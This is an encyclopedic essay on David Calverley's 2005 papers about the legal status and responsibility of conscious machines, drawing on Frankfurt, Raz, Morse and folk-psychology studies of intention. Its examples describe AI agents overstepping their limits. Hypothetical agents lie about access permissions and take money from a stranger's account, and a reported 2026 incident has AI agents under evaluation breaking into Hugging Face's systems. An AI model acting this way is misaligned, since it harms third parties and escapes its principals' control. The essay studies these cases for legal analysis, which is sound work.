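# David J. Calverley's 2005 papers on the legal status of conscious machines

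## The two papers and the view of law they start from

David J. Calverley is an American lawyer who gave two conference papers in 2005 on the legal status of conscious machines. Both concern what a machine would have to be like before the law could treat it as a person. In law, a "legal person" is anything that holds rights and duties. The category has never matched the human species, since corporations are legal persons and for long periods slaves were not. In *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine*, a master's thesis that reuses much of the earlier work, Calverley (2011) lists the usual marks of a legal person: it benefits from rights, can own property, and can sue and be sued. The law instead treats machines as things that persons own.

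Calverley came to the subject from legal practice. According to the biographical note to Calverley (2007), a published lecture, he had a law degree from Columbia and thirty years in private practice, mostly in complex litigation, with environmental work and clients in agricultural biotechnology. By 2005 he was also a research fellow at Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Technology. He had spoken on rights for an artificial intelligence at a meeting at Yale in 2003 and written on the ethics of AI design in 2004.

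The first of the two papers, "Toward a Method for Determining the Legal Status of a Conscious Machine", appeared in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005). AISB is the British-based Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, and the symposium met at the University of Hertfordshire on 12 and 13 April. Most of the other speakers dealt with robots, brain-inspired architectures or theories of experience. The chairs, Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, introduced Calverley's paper as a study of foundational issues in jurisprudence, particularly what the dispute between natural and positive conceptions of law implies for future artificial agents. They said he asked both what responsibilities such agents might have and what rights people should grant them, though the paper has far more on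 responsibility than on rights.

Calverley gave the second paper, "Additional Thoughts Concerning the Legal Status of a Nonbiological Machine", at a symposium on machine ethics that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. The contents list (AAAI 2005) also includes papers on Asimov's laws of robotics, a utilitarian robot, and programming duties in formal logic. Calverley asked about the standing of the machine itself, whereas those speakers mostly wanted to know how a machine should treat people.

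In his April paper, Calverley asked what it would take to hold a machine, rather than its developer, responsible for what the machine does, and he looked for the answer in a demanding kind of autonomy. In his November paper, he asked whether a "non-biological machine", as he now called it, could be a legal person, and he based his case on the machine acting intentionally, as ordinary people understand intention.

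The AISB paper also has a practical aim. Other writers had given some attention to designers' liability for what their software agents do, but Calverley had found no analysis of the criteria for holding the machine itself liable. He wanted criteria for both the people who will have to decide how to regulate such a machine and the engineers trying to build one. He thought a designer who means to claim that a machine is equivalent to a human should know, before the work is far along, whether the claim would meet the standards by which humans govern and judge each other.

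Calverley also saw a need for haste because he feared that moral objections could end the research before anyone had tested whether it could succeed. The theologian Michael LaChat had argued in 1986 that an experiment aimed at producing a self-aware, communicating person is immoral on its face. Calverley thought that as designers neared their goal, they might have to accept rules like those for experiments on humans and higher primates.

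### Solum's essay of 1992

The main earlier legal treatment was *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) by Lawrence Solum, then a professor at Loyola Law School. Solum granted that no program existing at the time would justify serious judicial inquiry into its personhood. He then worked through two imagined cases, one in which somebody tries to appoint an AI as a trustee and another in which an AI invokes the individual rights in the United States Constitution.

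Solum wanted to make progress on an old philosophical argument. John Searle had imagined a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols, and whose answers convince everyone outside that he understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either, however good its replies. Philosophers could argue about this from intuition indefinitely, but a court deciding whether an AI may serve as trustee would have to ask what practical difference the missing understanding makes. Solum held that practical differences ought to decide the matter. He added that the law contains accumulated practical judgements, which the public can inspect and criticise. But he did not think a legal answer settles the moral question, since enforcing a law has its own drawbacks and some laws are morally wrong.

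Solum used law to test ideas about the mind. Calverley also wanted it to give builders a standard to aim at. In the AISB paper he cites Solum only once, in the conclusion, for the point that the law will some day have to accommodate a machine of this kind. His debt to Solum is clearer in his December 2006 lecture, where he quotes Solum near the start on the value of a concrete legal setting.

### Consciousness, humans and persons

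Calverley doesn't try to solve the mind–body problem and seeks only a workable sense of "conscious". He distinguishes functional consciousness, which means behaving and processing information as a conscious being does, from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. In the AISB paper, he illustrates the distinction with an artefact that looks, talks and walks like a duck. On the functional view it is a conscious duck, but on the phenomenal view it must also feel "duckie" from the inside.

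The duck example is less precise than the distinction. Duck-like conduct establishes functional consciousness, because the term means nothing more, but it doesn't show whether the artefact feels anything. Many of Calverley's listeners in Hertfordshire were satisfied with functional consciousness. According to the chairs, researchers who took an "engineering" approach would consider themselves successful if they built a system that did the things for which a human needs consciousness, even if philosophers still had doubts. A court is in a similar position because it can judge only by conduct and testimony. In April 2005 Calverley still felt he had to answer critics who also required feeling, but by the end of 2006 he was saying outright that the law would treat whatever walks and quacks like a duck as a duck.

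He also allows that consciousness may come in degrees. People ascribe moral rights to a fetus, or to a patient in a persistent vegetative state, though neither shows all the signs of consciousness, so full human consciousness cannot be required for every right.

The remaining distinction is between human and person. Calverley traces "person" to the Latin *persona*, a word for an actor's mask that only later came to mean the human being behind it. In the AISB paper he separates the two words again, using "human" for members of *Homo sapiens* and "person" for conscious beings of any species, so the definition of "person" does not exclude machines. But a person in this sense is not necessarily a legal person. A corporation is a legal person although it has no consciousness of its own, and courts treat animals as property even though a conscious animal would be a person in Calverley's sense.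 He later redefined "person" as a creation of the law, which removed the difference. In 2005 he still needed an argument connecting his kind of personhood to legal personhood, and he looked for it in the purpose of law.

### Natural law and legal positivism

The AISB paper opens with a definition of law by Stephen Morse, a professor of law and psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. In *New Neuroscience, Old Problems* (2004), Morse called law a "socially constructed, intensely practical evaluative system of rules and institutions" that guides human action. Calverley then asks where such a system gets its authority and sketches the two traditions that have dominated the debate.

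Natural law theorists tie law to morality and hold that an unjust law is no law. Augustine and Aquinas traced law to God. Hugo Grotius and John Locke shifted the source to human beings, whose worth as individuals entitles them to govern their own actions, and the drafters of the American Declaration of Independence took up this idea. Kant held that people can use reason to work out which rules everyone could accept, and can then live by them. Among modern writers, John Finnis starts from a set of unranked basic goods and sees law as the way groups coordinate to reach them. Lon Fuller argued that a system for governing conduct by rules must have an internal morality. For Ronald Dworkin, legal principles are moral propositions that rest on past official acts such as statutes and precedents.

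Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, and that what it ought to be is a separate question. Jeremy Bentham, who called natural rights "nonsense on stilts", and his follower John Austin identified law with the commands of a sovereign. In their view, law gets its force from citizens' ability to predict what the sovereign will do to them if they disobey. H.L.A. Hart replied that threats are not enough, and that law also needs reasons why the sanctions properly apply and a shared convention, the "rule of recognition", by which judges accept something as law. Joseph Raz describes law as an institution that claims legitimate authority and points its subjects to the right reason for acting, without requiring them to consult morality to find it.

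The choice of tradition affects what legal status a conscious machine might have. A positivist would probably say that society must decide that status after open debate. A natural law theorist could argue that the machine has rights because of what it is, whatever a legislature decides. Yet Calverley notes that a strict reading of classical natural rights theory could permit people to make and exploit such a machine, provided that it counts as property and they can keep it from becoming a "runaway".

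Calverley concludes from the survey that, on either view, law consists of norms by which people govern their conduct, and that norms are useful only to someone who can reflect on them and act accordingly. Philosophers call such an agent a practical reasoner. This holds whether the norm comes from God, human nature or Parliament.

Austin's and Kant's theories do agree, but not on much. Austin's subject needs only to foresee a penalty and avoid it, which a machine might manage by calculating the consequences, while Kant's must find the rule by reason and adopt it. Calverley admits that his sketch is heavily simplified, and this matters here because the amount of reason a machine needs depends on whose theory one applies. The claim that lawmakers can sensibly command only practical reasoners also concerns duties, and it does not imply that only practical reasoners can hold rights. Calverley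 himself observes in the thesis that children and people with serious mental impairments count as persons for some legal purposes. The common ground therefore supports an account of responsibility much better than an account of legal personhood as a whole.

### Responsibility and the brain

On responsibility, Calverley again draws on Morse, along with the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. Morse claims that human action differs from everything else in nature because we explain it by reasons, which come from desires and beliefs, and not by mechanical causes alone. He argued this at a 2004 session of the US President's Council on Bioethics, *Neuroscience, Brain, and Behavior VI*.

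Morse asked the members to picture his arm going up in three situations. In the first, Gazzaniga, who is stronger, pulls it up against his will. In the second, Gazzaniga holds a gun to his head and orders him to raise it. In the third, Morse raises it himself to make a point to his audience. The arm moves the same way each time, and the movement always has a complete physical cause. But when Gazzaniga pulls the arm, Morse has not acted. At gunpoint he acts intentionally, though others may excuse him, and in the third situation he is fully responsible. A list of causes would not reveal these differences, and Morse concluded that "We don't hold brains responsible" for actions, but the people who perform them.

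He divided criminal responsibility into an act, a guilty state of mind such as intent, and a general capacity for rationality. He said that how much rationality is enough is a moral and political decision that no science can make. Other animals fall outside the system, he argued, because they have no rules in the human sense. "Where are the chimp legislatures?" he asked. He also used the term "folk psychology" for the everyday habit of explaining conduct by desires, beliefs and intentions, and Calverley would build his November paper on that term.

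Gazzaniga and his co-author Megan Steven reach a similar conclusion in a chapter that Calverley quotes beside Morse's. They write that neuroscientists will never find responsibility in the brain, because people ascribe it to one another under the rules of a society. Calverley presents the two accounts as variants of one idea, and they do agree on this point, but they differ on the role of free will in law. Gazzaniga and Steven say the legal system assumes a person who has freely chosen to act, and that neuroscience conflicts with this assumption because it shows the brain to be an automatic, rule-based device. Morse told the Council that free will is not a criterion of legal responsibility, and that the job of neuroscience is to explain how grey matter produces creatures who act for reasons.

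Calverley is open that he starts from Morse and Gazzaniga for a political reason. Their ideas were well placed to shape American policy because both had written for a conference on neuroscience and law organised by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Morse had then addressed the President's Council, and Gazzaniga sat on it. Calverley objected that saying neuroscience can never affect law, because responsibility is a human construction, tilts the debate against anyone who explains the mind in purely material terms. This criticism is harsher on Morse than his writing warrants. In an article with almost the same title, Morse wrote only that brain science is unlikely to alter legal doctrine fundamentally unless it radically changes how we conceive of ourselves, and he could easily imagine substantial changes to particular doctrines.

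Morse looks back over evolution and asks why humans have laws and chimpanzees do not. In the AISB paper, Calverley replies by asking instead about the future, and whether any conditions, if they came about, would plausibly require people to reconsider their own position in the world and the place of law in it. Morse's statement that only human beings are fully intentional then describes only the present, and a future machine might make it false.

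Calverley treats the Morse–Gazzaniga view as an obstacle for anyone who claims that a machine could be responsible, but the view also leaves room for that claim. If responsibility does not reside in neurons, the lack of neurons cannot by itself rule a machine out. And if Gazzaniga and Steven are right that the human brain is an automatic, rule-following device, being such a device does not disqualify a machine either.

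Their further claim that responsibility is a matter of social choice creates a difficulty. On that view, a society could decline to hold any machine responsible, however it behaved, and no list of conditions would prove that society factually wrong. But according to a review in American Scientist, Gazzaniga also requires that the person's behaviour was unconstrained, so that he or she could have done otherwise. A machine might meet or fail that requirement. Calverley needed a similar characteristic, one that courts already look for in human beings and that someone could, at least in principle, look for in a machine.

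## Autonomy and responsibility: the test in the first paper

The characteristic Calverley chose was autonomy. Engineers already used the word for "autonomous agents", programs that work without a developer's direct control, and some regarded such programs as a first step towards a conscious machine. In the AISB paper, Calverley asks whether any kind of autonomy amounts to what lawyers mean by responsibility. He doesn't set out his argument formally, but it has roughly these steps:

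1. Law guides conduct by norms, so it presupposes subjects who can reflect on a norm and act on the result.
2. Human beings can do this because they are autonomous, in the sense that they can take a view of their own desires and change which of them they act on.
3. Autonomy of this kind is what makes a human being responsible in law.
4. A machine that only pursues an operator's goals lacks it, and the operator answers for what the machine does.
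5. Nobody has shown that a machine could never have it.
6. If a machine did have it, responsibility could pass from the developer to the machine.
7. If the machine could also shape its desires by the law, it could obey the law whatever its original program, and people could deny it a certain level of rights only by an illogical appeal to species.

Calverley hedges nearly every step of his argument and concludes only that he has seen nothing that would necessarily prevent a machine from becoming a legally competent actor, so the fact that no such machine exists doesn't refute him. The claim that autonomy is what makes human beings responsible is easier to challenge, because critics can check it against existing law.

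### Three senses of autonomy

Calverley takes three senses of "autonomy" from a 2003 survey by the researchers Henry Hexmoor, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. A device can be autonomous in relation to its user, faithfully carrying the user's preferences and acting on them. It can be autonomous in relation to other agents, using its knowledge and some discretion to negotiate with them to get tasks done. It can also govern itself by managing its internal capabilities, its liberties and what it lets itself experience of the outside world. Calverley links this last sense to the philosopher Margaret Boden's idea of an agent that is original and unguided by outside sources.

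Calverley thinks only self-government comes close to what the law requires for responsibility. A device that carries out its user's preferences defers to the user. A negotiating agent has more latitude, but its operator has decided beforehand how much weight each outcome should have. Because someone else sets the priorities in both cases, Calverley infers that neither is the "competent causal agent" of any legally significant consequence. He also warns that lawyers may misunderstand the term "autonomous agents". In law an agent acts under the direction and control of a principal, so lawyers may assume that the controlled kinds are the only ones that matter.

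Even a self-governing machine must get its first values from somebody, much as a child gets them from parents and teachers. If getting values from others ruled out responsibility, no human would be responsible either. Calverley's argument therefore requires a machine that can form its own view of the goals it started with, and he found a description of that ability in the work of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

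### Frankfurt's account of the will

Frankfurt was useful to Calverley for two reasons. One was Frankfurt's attack on the idea that people are responsible only for acts they could have avoided, a condition close to the one Gazzaniga had set. In Frankfurt's counterexamples, as described by Greenspan, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, someone decides to act for his own reasons, unaware that other causes would have produced the same act anyway. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. If Frankfurt is right, a machine whose program allows only one outcome may still be responsible for it.

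The other was Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's will is the desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a more specific kind of second-order desire, which Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a handout for a metaphysics course, defines as "a wanting that something be your will". Frankfurt imagined a doctor who has a second-order desire without the matching volition, because he wants to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand his patients but doesn't want the craving to make him take any.

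Frankfurt used addicts to show why volitions matter. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to prevail. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own will moved him. Another addict may have the same conflicting desires but not care which prevails. Frankfurt called this addict a "wanton" and held that he is not a person, though he may be human. On this account, people have free will when they can make their will conform to their second-order volitions.

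Calverley's paraphrase departs from Frankfurt's essay in several places. He describes a second-order volition as wanting one's second-order desire to control the first-order one, and says this volition motivates the second-order desire. For Frankfurt, the volition is itself a second-order desire, and its object is a first-order desire. Read literally, Calverley's version adds a third level and makes the test harder to pass. He also says the person is autonomous so long as she is "satisfied" with the desire, a condition that comes from Frankfurt's later work.

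Calverley also says that Frankfurt uses "person" to mean "human". This is a misreading, because Frankfurt's wanton can be human but is not a person. McDonald, writing in the journal *Existenz*, notes that Frankfurt rejected P.F. Strawson's definition of a person, an individual with both consciousness and bodily characteristics, because it fits other animals too. Calverley's own definition, a conscious being of any species, is just as broad, so it would count a conscious mouse as a person, while Frankfurt's would not. Frankfurt's actual view would have served Calverley better, since it ties personhood to the structure of the will and leaves room for persons who are not human.

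Calverley's most consequential departure is to equate this autonomy, which he calls autonomy in the strong sense, with responsibility. The symposium's chairs had listed autonomy and responsibility as separate features that a builder might try to give a robot. Frankfurt also kept them apart. Oxford University Press, in its *"Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" Discussion Questions*, asks students to explain why Frankfurt thinks someone can be morally responsible without a free will. His example is an addict who is glad to be addicted. The addict's will isn't free, because the craving would make him take the drug whatever he thought of it, but he takes it willingly and may be responsible for doing so.

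Criminal courts are even less interested in how defendants regard their own desires. They generally convict a thief who steals to pay for an addiction he hates, and they would convict a wanton who understood what he was doing. Morse's list of what criminal responsibility requires doesn't include second-order volitions. Strong autonomy may therefore be enough for responsibility, but existing law doesn't require it. Calverley's test could excuse a machine that a court would convict if it were human. In November he turned to intentional action, which is much closer to what prosecutors have to prove.

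### The errand

Calverley tests his distinction on an example with two versions. In the first, he programs an agent to find a set of documents on the Internet, gives it search criteria and lets it choose its own means. The agent either falsely tells another agent that it has permission to use a particular computer, or finds the documents on a site that charges for access and manipulates another computer into paying from a stranger's bank account. The agent's only constraints are its instructions, which don't rule out either action.

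Calverley thinks the law would have little difficulty here. It would ignore the agent's "autonomy" and treat the programmer as the real actor because he set the chain of events in motion. One available rule is strict products liability, which makes a supplier pay for harm from a defective product even if the supplier took care.

That is a sound answer to the question of who should compensate the victims. But Calverley describes the harm as fraud, and to convict the programmer of fraud, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that he meant to deceive somebody. The programmer only wanted some documents, so he might have to compensate the victims without being guilty of a crime, and there would be no other culprit. Calverley does not discuss this gap, although it is one of the better reasons for asking whether a machine could itself be guilty.

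A recent case resembles the errand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. In the complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

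In both cases people set a task and the agents took a harmful route that nobody had asked for. Like Calverley, Bonta places responsibility on the people behind the agents. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that he refused at a press conference to "pass off the blame to machines". His legal argument differs from Calverley's, though, because strict liability doesn't depend on fault, whereas Bonta accuses OpenAI itself of testing the models without enough safeguards and misleading the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

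The lawsuit is not evidence that the agents lacked strong autonomy. Software can't be a defendant and has no money to pay a judgment, so Bonta would have had to sue OpenAI even if every agent had second-order volitions. A ruling against OpenAI wouldn't prove that the agents bore no responsibility either, since a court can hold an employer and an employee liable for the same wrong. Calverley writes of responsibility shifting from the developer to the machine, as if no one could blame the machine without first clearing the developer. His argument doesn't require this, and a developer facing a lawsuit would have an obvious interest in claiming it.

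### The birthday present

In the second version, Calverley mentions that he would like to read a certain document, without instructing anyone to get it. A friend who is a conscious machine hears this and decides, out of friendliness and social convention, to get it for him as a birthday present. The machine then commits much the same wrongs as the agent on the errand.

Calverley feels that "something more human like" has happened. He says that if the machine is autonomous in the strong sense, people could, at least from a functional viewpoint, treat it as the equivalent of a human and hold it responsible. He only expressed a wish, and people aren't usually held responsible for what their friends do in response to such remarks.

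But Calverley has changed several things at once, and it isn't clear which of them matters. The lack of an instruction can't be enough. A dog may bring its owner a neighbour's newspaper without any command, and a company could program a shopping assistant to anticipate what its customers want. Neither becomes responsible by acting unasked, and the company would still be responsible for what its assistant did.

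The machine's motive looks more promising. Calverley identifies its second-order volition as the desire to be a good friend and comply with social convention. By Frankfurt's definitions, though, this may be only a first-order desire to do friendly and conventional things. To have a second-order volition, the machine must care which of its desires moves it to act. Suppose it wants both to please its friend and to be honest, and wants to act on the first desire. If it then commits the fraud, it has acted on a desire it endorses. If it wanted to act on its desire to be honest but committed the fraud anyway, it resembles the unwilling addict. Calverley's story fits both cases, as well as a wanton machine that never considered which desire to act on.

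He also stipulates that the friend is conscious. The example can therefore help people decide what they would say about such a machine, but it gives them no reason to expect that anybody could build one.

### How law would guide the machine

To explain how law could govern a machine like this, Calverley uses a distinction from Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) between ordinary reasons, which people weigh against each other, and exclusionary reasons, which are reasons for not acting on certain other reasons. The birthday machine has an ordinary reason to lie to get into a computer, which is that its friend would enjoy the document. If it accepts the law against fraud as authoritative, it sets that enjoyment aside as a reason for lying, rather than weighing it against the victim's loss, and looks for another present.

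Calverley translates this into Frankfurt's terms by saying that law acts at the level of second-order volitions, where it inhibits some first-order desires and removes them from the range of acceptable options. Anyone who has access to the law as information can then choose whether to arrange her desires or actions to fit it. He compares legal rules to the "somatic markers" described by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, bodily feelings that steer people towards some choices and away from others. Like the average human, the machine needn't know the whole law and could get by with rules of thumb that give good enough answers.

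The translation is imperfect because Raz was writing about reasons and Calverley is writing about desires. A taxpayer may still want to keep her money and have no wish to be the sort of person whom tax law moves. She still has a reason to pay, and the tax authority requires only that she does. Calverley sees a different difficulty. He holds that accepting law as a guide doesn't make an agent less autonomous, but concedes that anarchists such as Robert Paul Wolff would disagree. Wolff argued that truly autonomous people can't treat a command as binding merely because of who gave it.

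Raz's idea suggests that people could test a machine by telling it about a new rule and seeing whether it drops a plan that the rule forbids, even though the plan would serve its goals. But a designer could produce the same conduct by installing a filter that blocks prohibited actions, and a machine with such a filter might have no attitude to its own desires. To tell the two kinds of machine apart, someone would have to know how they worked internally.

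### Feeling, biology and evidence

Calverley expects critics to say he has begged the question of whether the machine feels anything. He replies that being phenomenally conscious means knowing what it is like to be something, and that this "looks a lot like" being a person in Frankfurt's sense. If a machine can form the wish to be a good friend, act on it and be satisfied with the result, he asks, doesn't that imply phenomenal consciousness?

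A second-order volition doesn't obviously require feeling. It is a relation between desires. If a machine can have a desire in a purely functional sense, as a state that directs its behaviour towards a goal, then it can presumably have desires about its desires in the same sense, without feeling anything. If real desires do require feeling, Calverley assumed that the machine had feelings when he gave it a desire to please its friend. Either way, adding second-order desires doesn't settle whether the machine feels anything. He phrased the point as a question. In the 2006 lecture, Calverley took Solum to mean that functional consciousness is enough for legal purposes, and remarked that this dismisses a whole range of theories.

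Calverley also reports an objection from John Searle and others that only biological systems can have second-order volitions. Searle's own position was slightly less restrictive. He held that minds depend on the causal powers of brains, which a program alone can't supply, but he allowed that an artefact with equivalent powers might think. Calverley answers that other researchers had begun to explore how non-biological systems might do what Searle denied they could, and that attempts to build a conscious machine may settle the question empirically.

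An experiment can settle the dispute only if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as success. Searle designed his Chinese room to show that perfect answers don't prove understanding, so someone who accepts his argument will not change his mind because a machine brings him a birthday present. Calverley's reply works better against the milder view that no machine will ever behave as though it had second-order volitions, because a machine that did so would refute it.

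The lack of an agreed standard is also the main practical weakness of the AISB paper. Its title describes the work as a step "toward a method". Calverley says that responsibility could shift to the machine if a claim of strong autonomy is plausible, and that it would be logical to regard the machine as able to obey the law if someone can "plausibly present empirical evidence" that it bases second-order volitions on law. But he doesn't explain what would support either claim or how a court should examine the evidence. He does call the paper an initial attempt and its steps tentative. His 2011 thesis still leaves it to the designer to establish that the machine shows "certain specified behaviors or characteristics".

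Calverley admits that no one can observe another being's experience directly, but he suggests it may help that a machine's development is more transparent than a biological system's. Developers can keep complete records of how they made a machine, copy it, and run the copies under different conditions, none of which anyone can do with a human defendant. In a program with explicitly written goals, an engineer might be able to point to the part that ranks one goal above another. This transparency is less likely to help with systems that acquire their behaviour through training, because a full record of the training doesn't show what the system wants, if it wants anything. The Associated Press reports that in the California case, Bonta cites OpenAI's own finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

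### Building a conscious machine in stages

An empirical answer would also require building the machine, and Calverley warns that this may be wrong in itself. LaChat had objected to creating a person, and Calverley extends the objection to the intermediate stages of development. Designers might add modules for sentience, detecting painful stimuli and language one at a time, or these abilities might emerge as the machine learns. Some people could call this immoral, he writes, for the same reasons others give for defending animals and fetuses. A machine that acquired a sense of pain before language might suffer without being able to tell anyone.

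Calverley adds that designers who aim at human equivalence but ignore such concerns might be guilty of speciesism, a term the philosopher Peter Singer popularised for bias in favour of one's own species. Calverley quotes J.J.C. Smart, who wrote in 1973 that the difference between a morality for one species and a morality for all sentient beings would become a live issue if humans could develop a species superior to their own.

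Strong autonomy does not protect the unfinished machines, because it marks the point at which a machine becomes a moral agent, one that others can hold responsible. Designers would reach that point late, if at all, and a machine might be a moral patient, one that people can wrong, well before then. LaChat called the experiment immoral only *prima facie*, so a good enough reason might still justify it. But Calverley acknowledges that anyone who grants a conscious machine rights simply because it exists faces LaChat's objection again, since those rights would also count against the experiments that produce it.

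## Acting intentionally: the test in the second paper

In November 2005, Calverley proposed a test that a machine could pass without second-order volitions. He argued that law rests on folk psychology, which Morse had described to the President's Council. Psychologists had studied how people use folk psychology to explain each other's conduct, so a lawyer could rely on research rather than intuition to learn what ordinary people mean by "acting intentionally". If a machine can act intentionally in that ordinary sense, Calverley thought, there is a principled argument for treating it as a legal person.

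In the paper's abstract, Calverley claims only that intentionality can support "at least one leg" of such an argument, and he doesn't name the others there. In the December 2006 lecture (Calverley 2007), he thought that intentionality and autonomy together would probably keep a machine from being seen purely as property.

Calverley gives the reasoning in more detail in his 2011 thesis. He admits that on a strict positivist view lawmakers could define "legal person" however they liked, as Humpty Dumpty does with words. He prefers to think that law borrows its concepts from outside. One could then ask people what they would accept as a legal person and build a definition from their common-sense answers.

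Intention usually has a narrower role in law, though. Criminal courts use it to decide what a defendant has done, after accepting that the defendant can be charged. A newborn baby is a legal person but intends nothing, so acting intentionally can't be a general requirement for legal personhood. Calverley can claim only that it counts in a machine's favour.

### Two meanings of intentionality

Since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, philosophers have used "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts are about things. Calverley's example in the thesis is the statement that the White House is in Washington, which is about both the White House and Washington. A belief is still about something while the believer sleeps, so intentionality in this sense doesn't require consciousness. In ordinary speech and in law, though, doing something intentionally means doing it deliberately. A man may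 think about his aunt's vase all afternoon and then break it by accident. His thoughts have intentionality in Brentano's sense, but he didn't break the vase intentionally.

Calverley needs only the everyday sense of "intentional", but he can't ignore the philosophical one entirely, because acting deliberately requires beliefs, and beliefs have to be about something. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument that a program's symbols mean nothing to the machine will deny that the machine has beliefs, and therefore that it ever acts deliberately.

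### What ordinary people require

For the everyday sense, Calverley relies on research that the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 1997. They concluded that people call an action intentional when the agent has:

- a desire for some outcome
- a belief that the action will lead to that outcome
- an intention to perform the action
- the skill to perform it
- awareness of performing it

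Desire and belief give rise to an intention, but doing something intentionally also requires skill and awareness. An intention is more than a desire. In *Judging Mens Rea* (the legal term for a guilty mind), Malle and Nelson (2003) explain that people intend only their own actions, so someone can want rain but can't intend it. People also form intentions by reasoning and commit themselves to carrying them out.

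Malle and Knobe first checked whether people share a concept of intentional action. Participants rated 20 behaviours on a scale from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half of them read a definition first, but the definition made no difference to how well they agreed. Agreement was high: each person's ratings correlated at 0.80 on average with those of the rest. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications, the larger with 817 people, that support these findings.

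The researchers then asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Twenty offered only synonyms such as "on purpose". Intention came up most often in the definitions (51%), followed by belief (39%), desire (27%) and awareness (23%). Nobody mentioned all four, so the researchers reconstructed the model from many partial answers.

Nobody mentioned skill either, and its importance emerged only when students judged particular cases. In one story, a beginner at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, and then misses badly. Most students agreed that he had wanted to hit it, but only 16% said he had done so intentionally. When he hit it twice in a row, 55% called even the first hit intentional. Another 132 students read about David, who tosses a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a film. If David wanted to go and knew which side stood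 for going, 81% said he had tried to make the coin land on that side. Only 3% said he had done so intentionally, but this rose to 76% when the story added that he had learned to control the toss. Every version implied that David knew what he was doing, so the experiment didn't test awareness. The evidence for that component comes mainly from the students' definitions.

All these participants were judging human beings. Their answers show what people look for once they are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to someone, but not whether they would attribute them to a machine.

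### Applying the test to the birthday present

In the thesis, Calverley says the conscious machine that gets him a document as a birthday present would meet these criteria, though he doesn't go through them one by one. Suppose the machine pays for the document from a stranger's bank account. It desires that its friend have the document. It believes that the website will release the document on payment and that a certain instruction to the bank's computer will produce the payment. It forms an intention when, after comparing this plan with others, it settles on sending that instruction.

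Skill matters if the machine needs a password. A machine that can reliably get past the bank's security has the skill, while one that gets the password with a single random guess resembles the beginner at darts. In the lecture, Calverley illustrated missing skill with somebody who wants to fly to the moon and jumps off a bridge. The darts player is the better example because he succeeds and people still don't say he did it intentionally. Awareness requires the machine to register whose account it is using. If it mistook the account for its own, it would have intentionally made a payment but not intentionally taken the stranger's money.

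The agent on the errand could also pass. It has a goal, information about how to reach it, a chosen plan, the ability to carry out the plan and a record of what it is doing. Somebody else gave it the goal, but none of the five components depends on where a desire comes from. A soldier who fires on command still fires intentionally. In April, Calverley treated this agent as its programmer's instrument, but the November test gives him no reason to do so. He would still need strong autonomy to distinguish the two machines, which is presumably why he kept using both tests.

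### Where courts and ordinary people differ

Calverley's premise that law rests on folk psychology is only partly true of intention. The English judge Lord Lane said in 1986 that if a man realises his actions will almost inevitably cause death or serious harm, a jury may find it irresistible to infer that he intended that result, however little he wanted it. Malle and Nelson object that people don't ordinarily talk this way. A dentist knows her patient will feel pain, but few would say she intends it. They also cite a count of 78 different mental states in American federal statutes.

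Malle and Nelson illustrate the gap with the case of Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through another woman's letter box and lit it. The fire killed the woman's two daughters. Mrs Hyam said that she had only meant to frighten their mother into leaving town and had never thought she could kill anyone. When 20 groups of students discussed a version of the case, 16 concluded that she hadn't killed the girls intentionally. Malle and Nelson don't think this makes her innocent, but they want the law to find another name for what she did wrong.

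Calverley knew their article, and in the thesis he concedes that the law is "hopelessly confused" about intention in many places. He replies that he can keep to the folk definition because he is using the concept theoretically. That is fair for an argument about what the law could recognise, but a court trying a machine would have to apply the statute's definition, and a machine could meet one definition without meeting the other.

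Knobe's later work raises a different problem, which is that ordinary people's use of "intentionally" depends partly on their moral views. In his best-known example, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment and he cares just as little, most deny that he helped it intentionally. *Intentional action in folk psychology* (Knobe 2003), the paper that Calverley cites, reports four experiments in which the moral qualities of a behaviour strongly influenced whether people called it intentional. According to Malle's summary of one of Knobe's results in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, people deciding whether an action was intentional disregard a lack of skill when the action has moral consequences,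 but take it into account in an almost identical neutral case.

A machine's chances of passing Calverley's test may therefore depend on whether it has done something bad. Suppose it guesses the password by luck and takes the stranger's money. Someone outraged by the theft may say that the machine took the money intentionally. If it had guessed the password to return money the stranger had lost, the same person might call its success a fluke. People might then see enough intention in machines to blame them but not to thank them. The reasoning would also be circular, because the observer's wish to blame the machine would help produce the evidence that it deserves blame.

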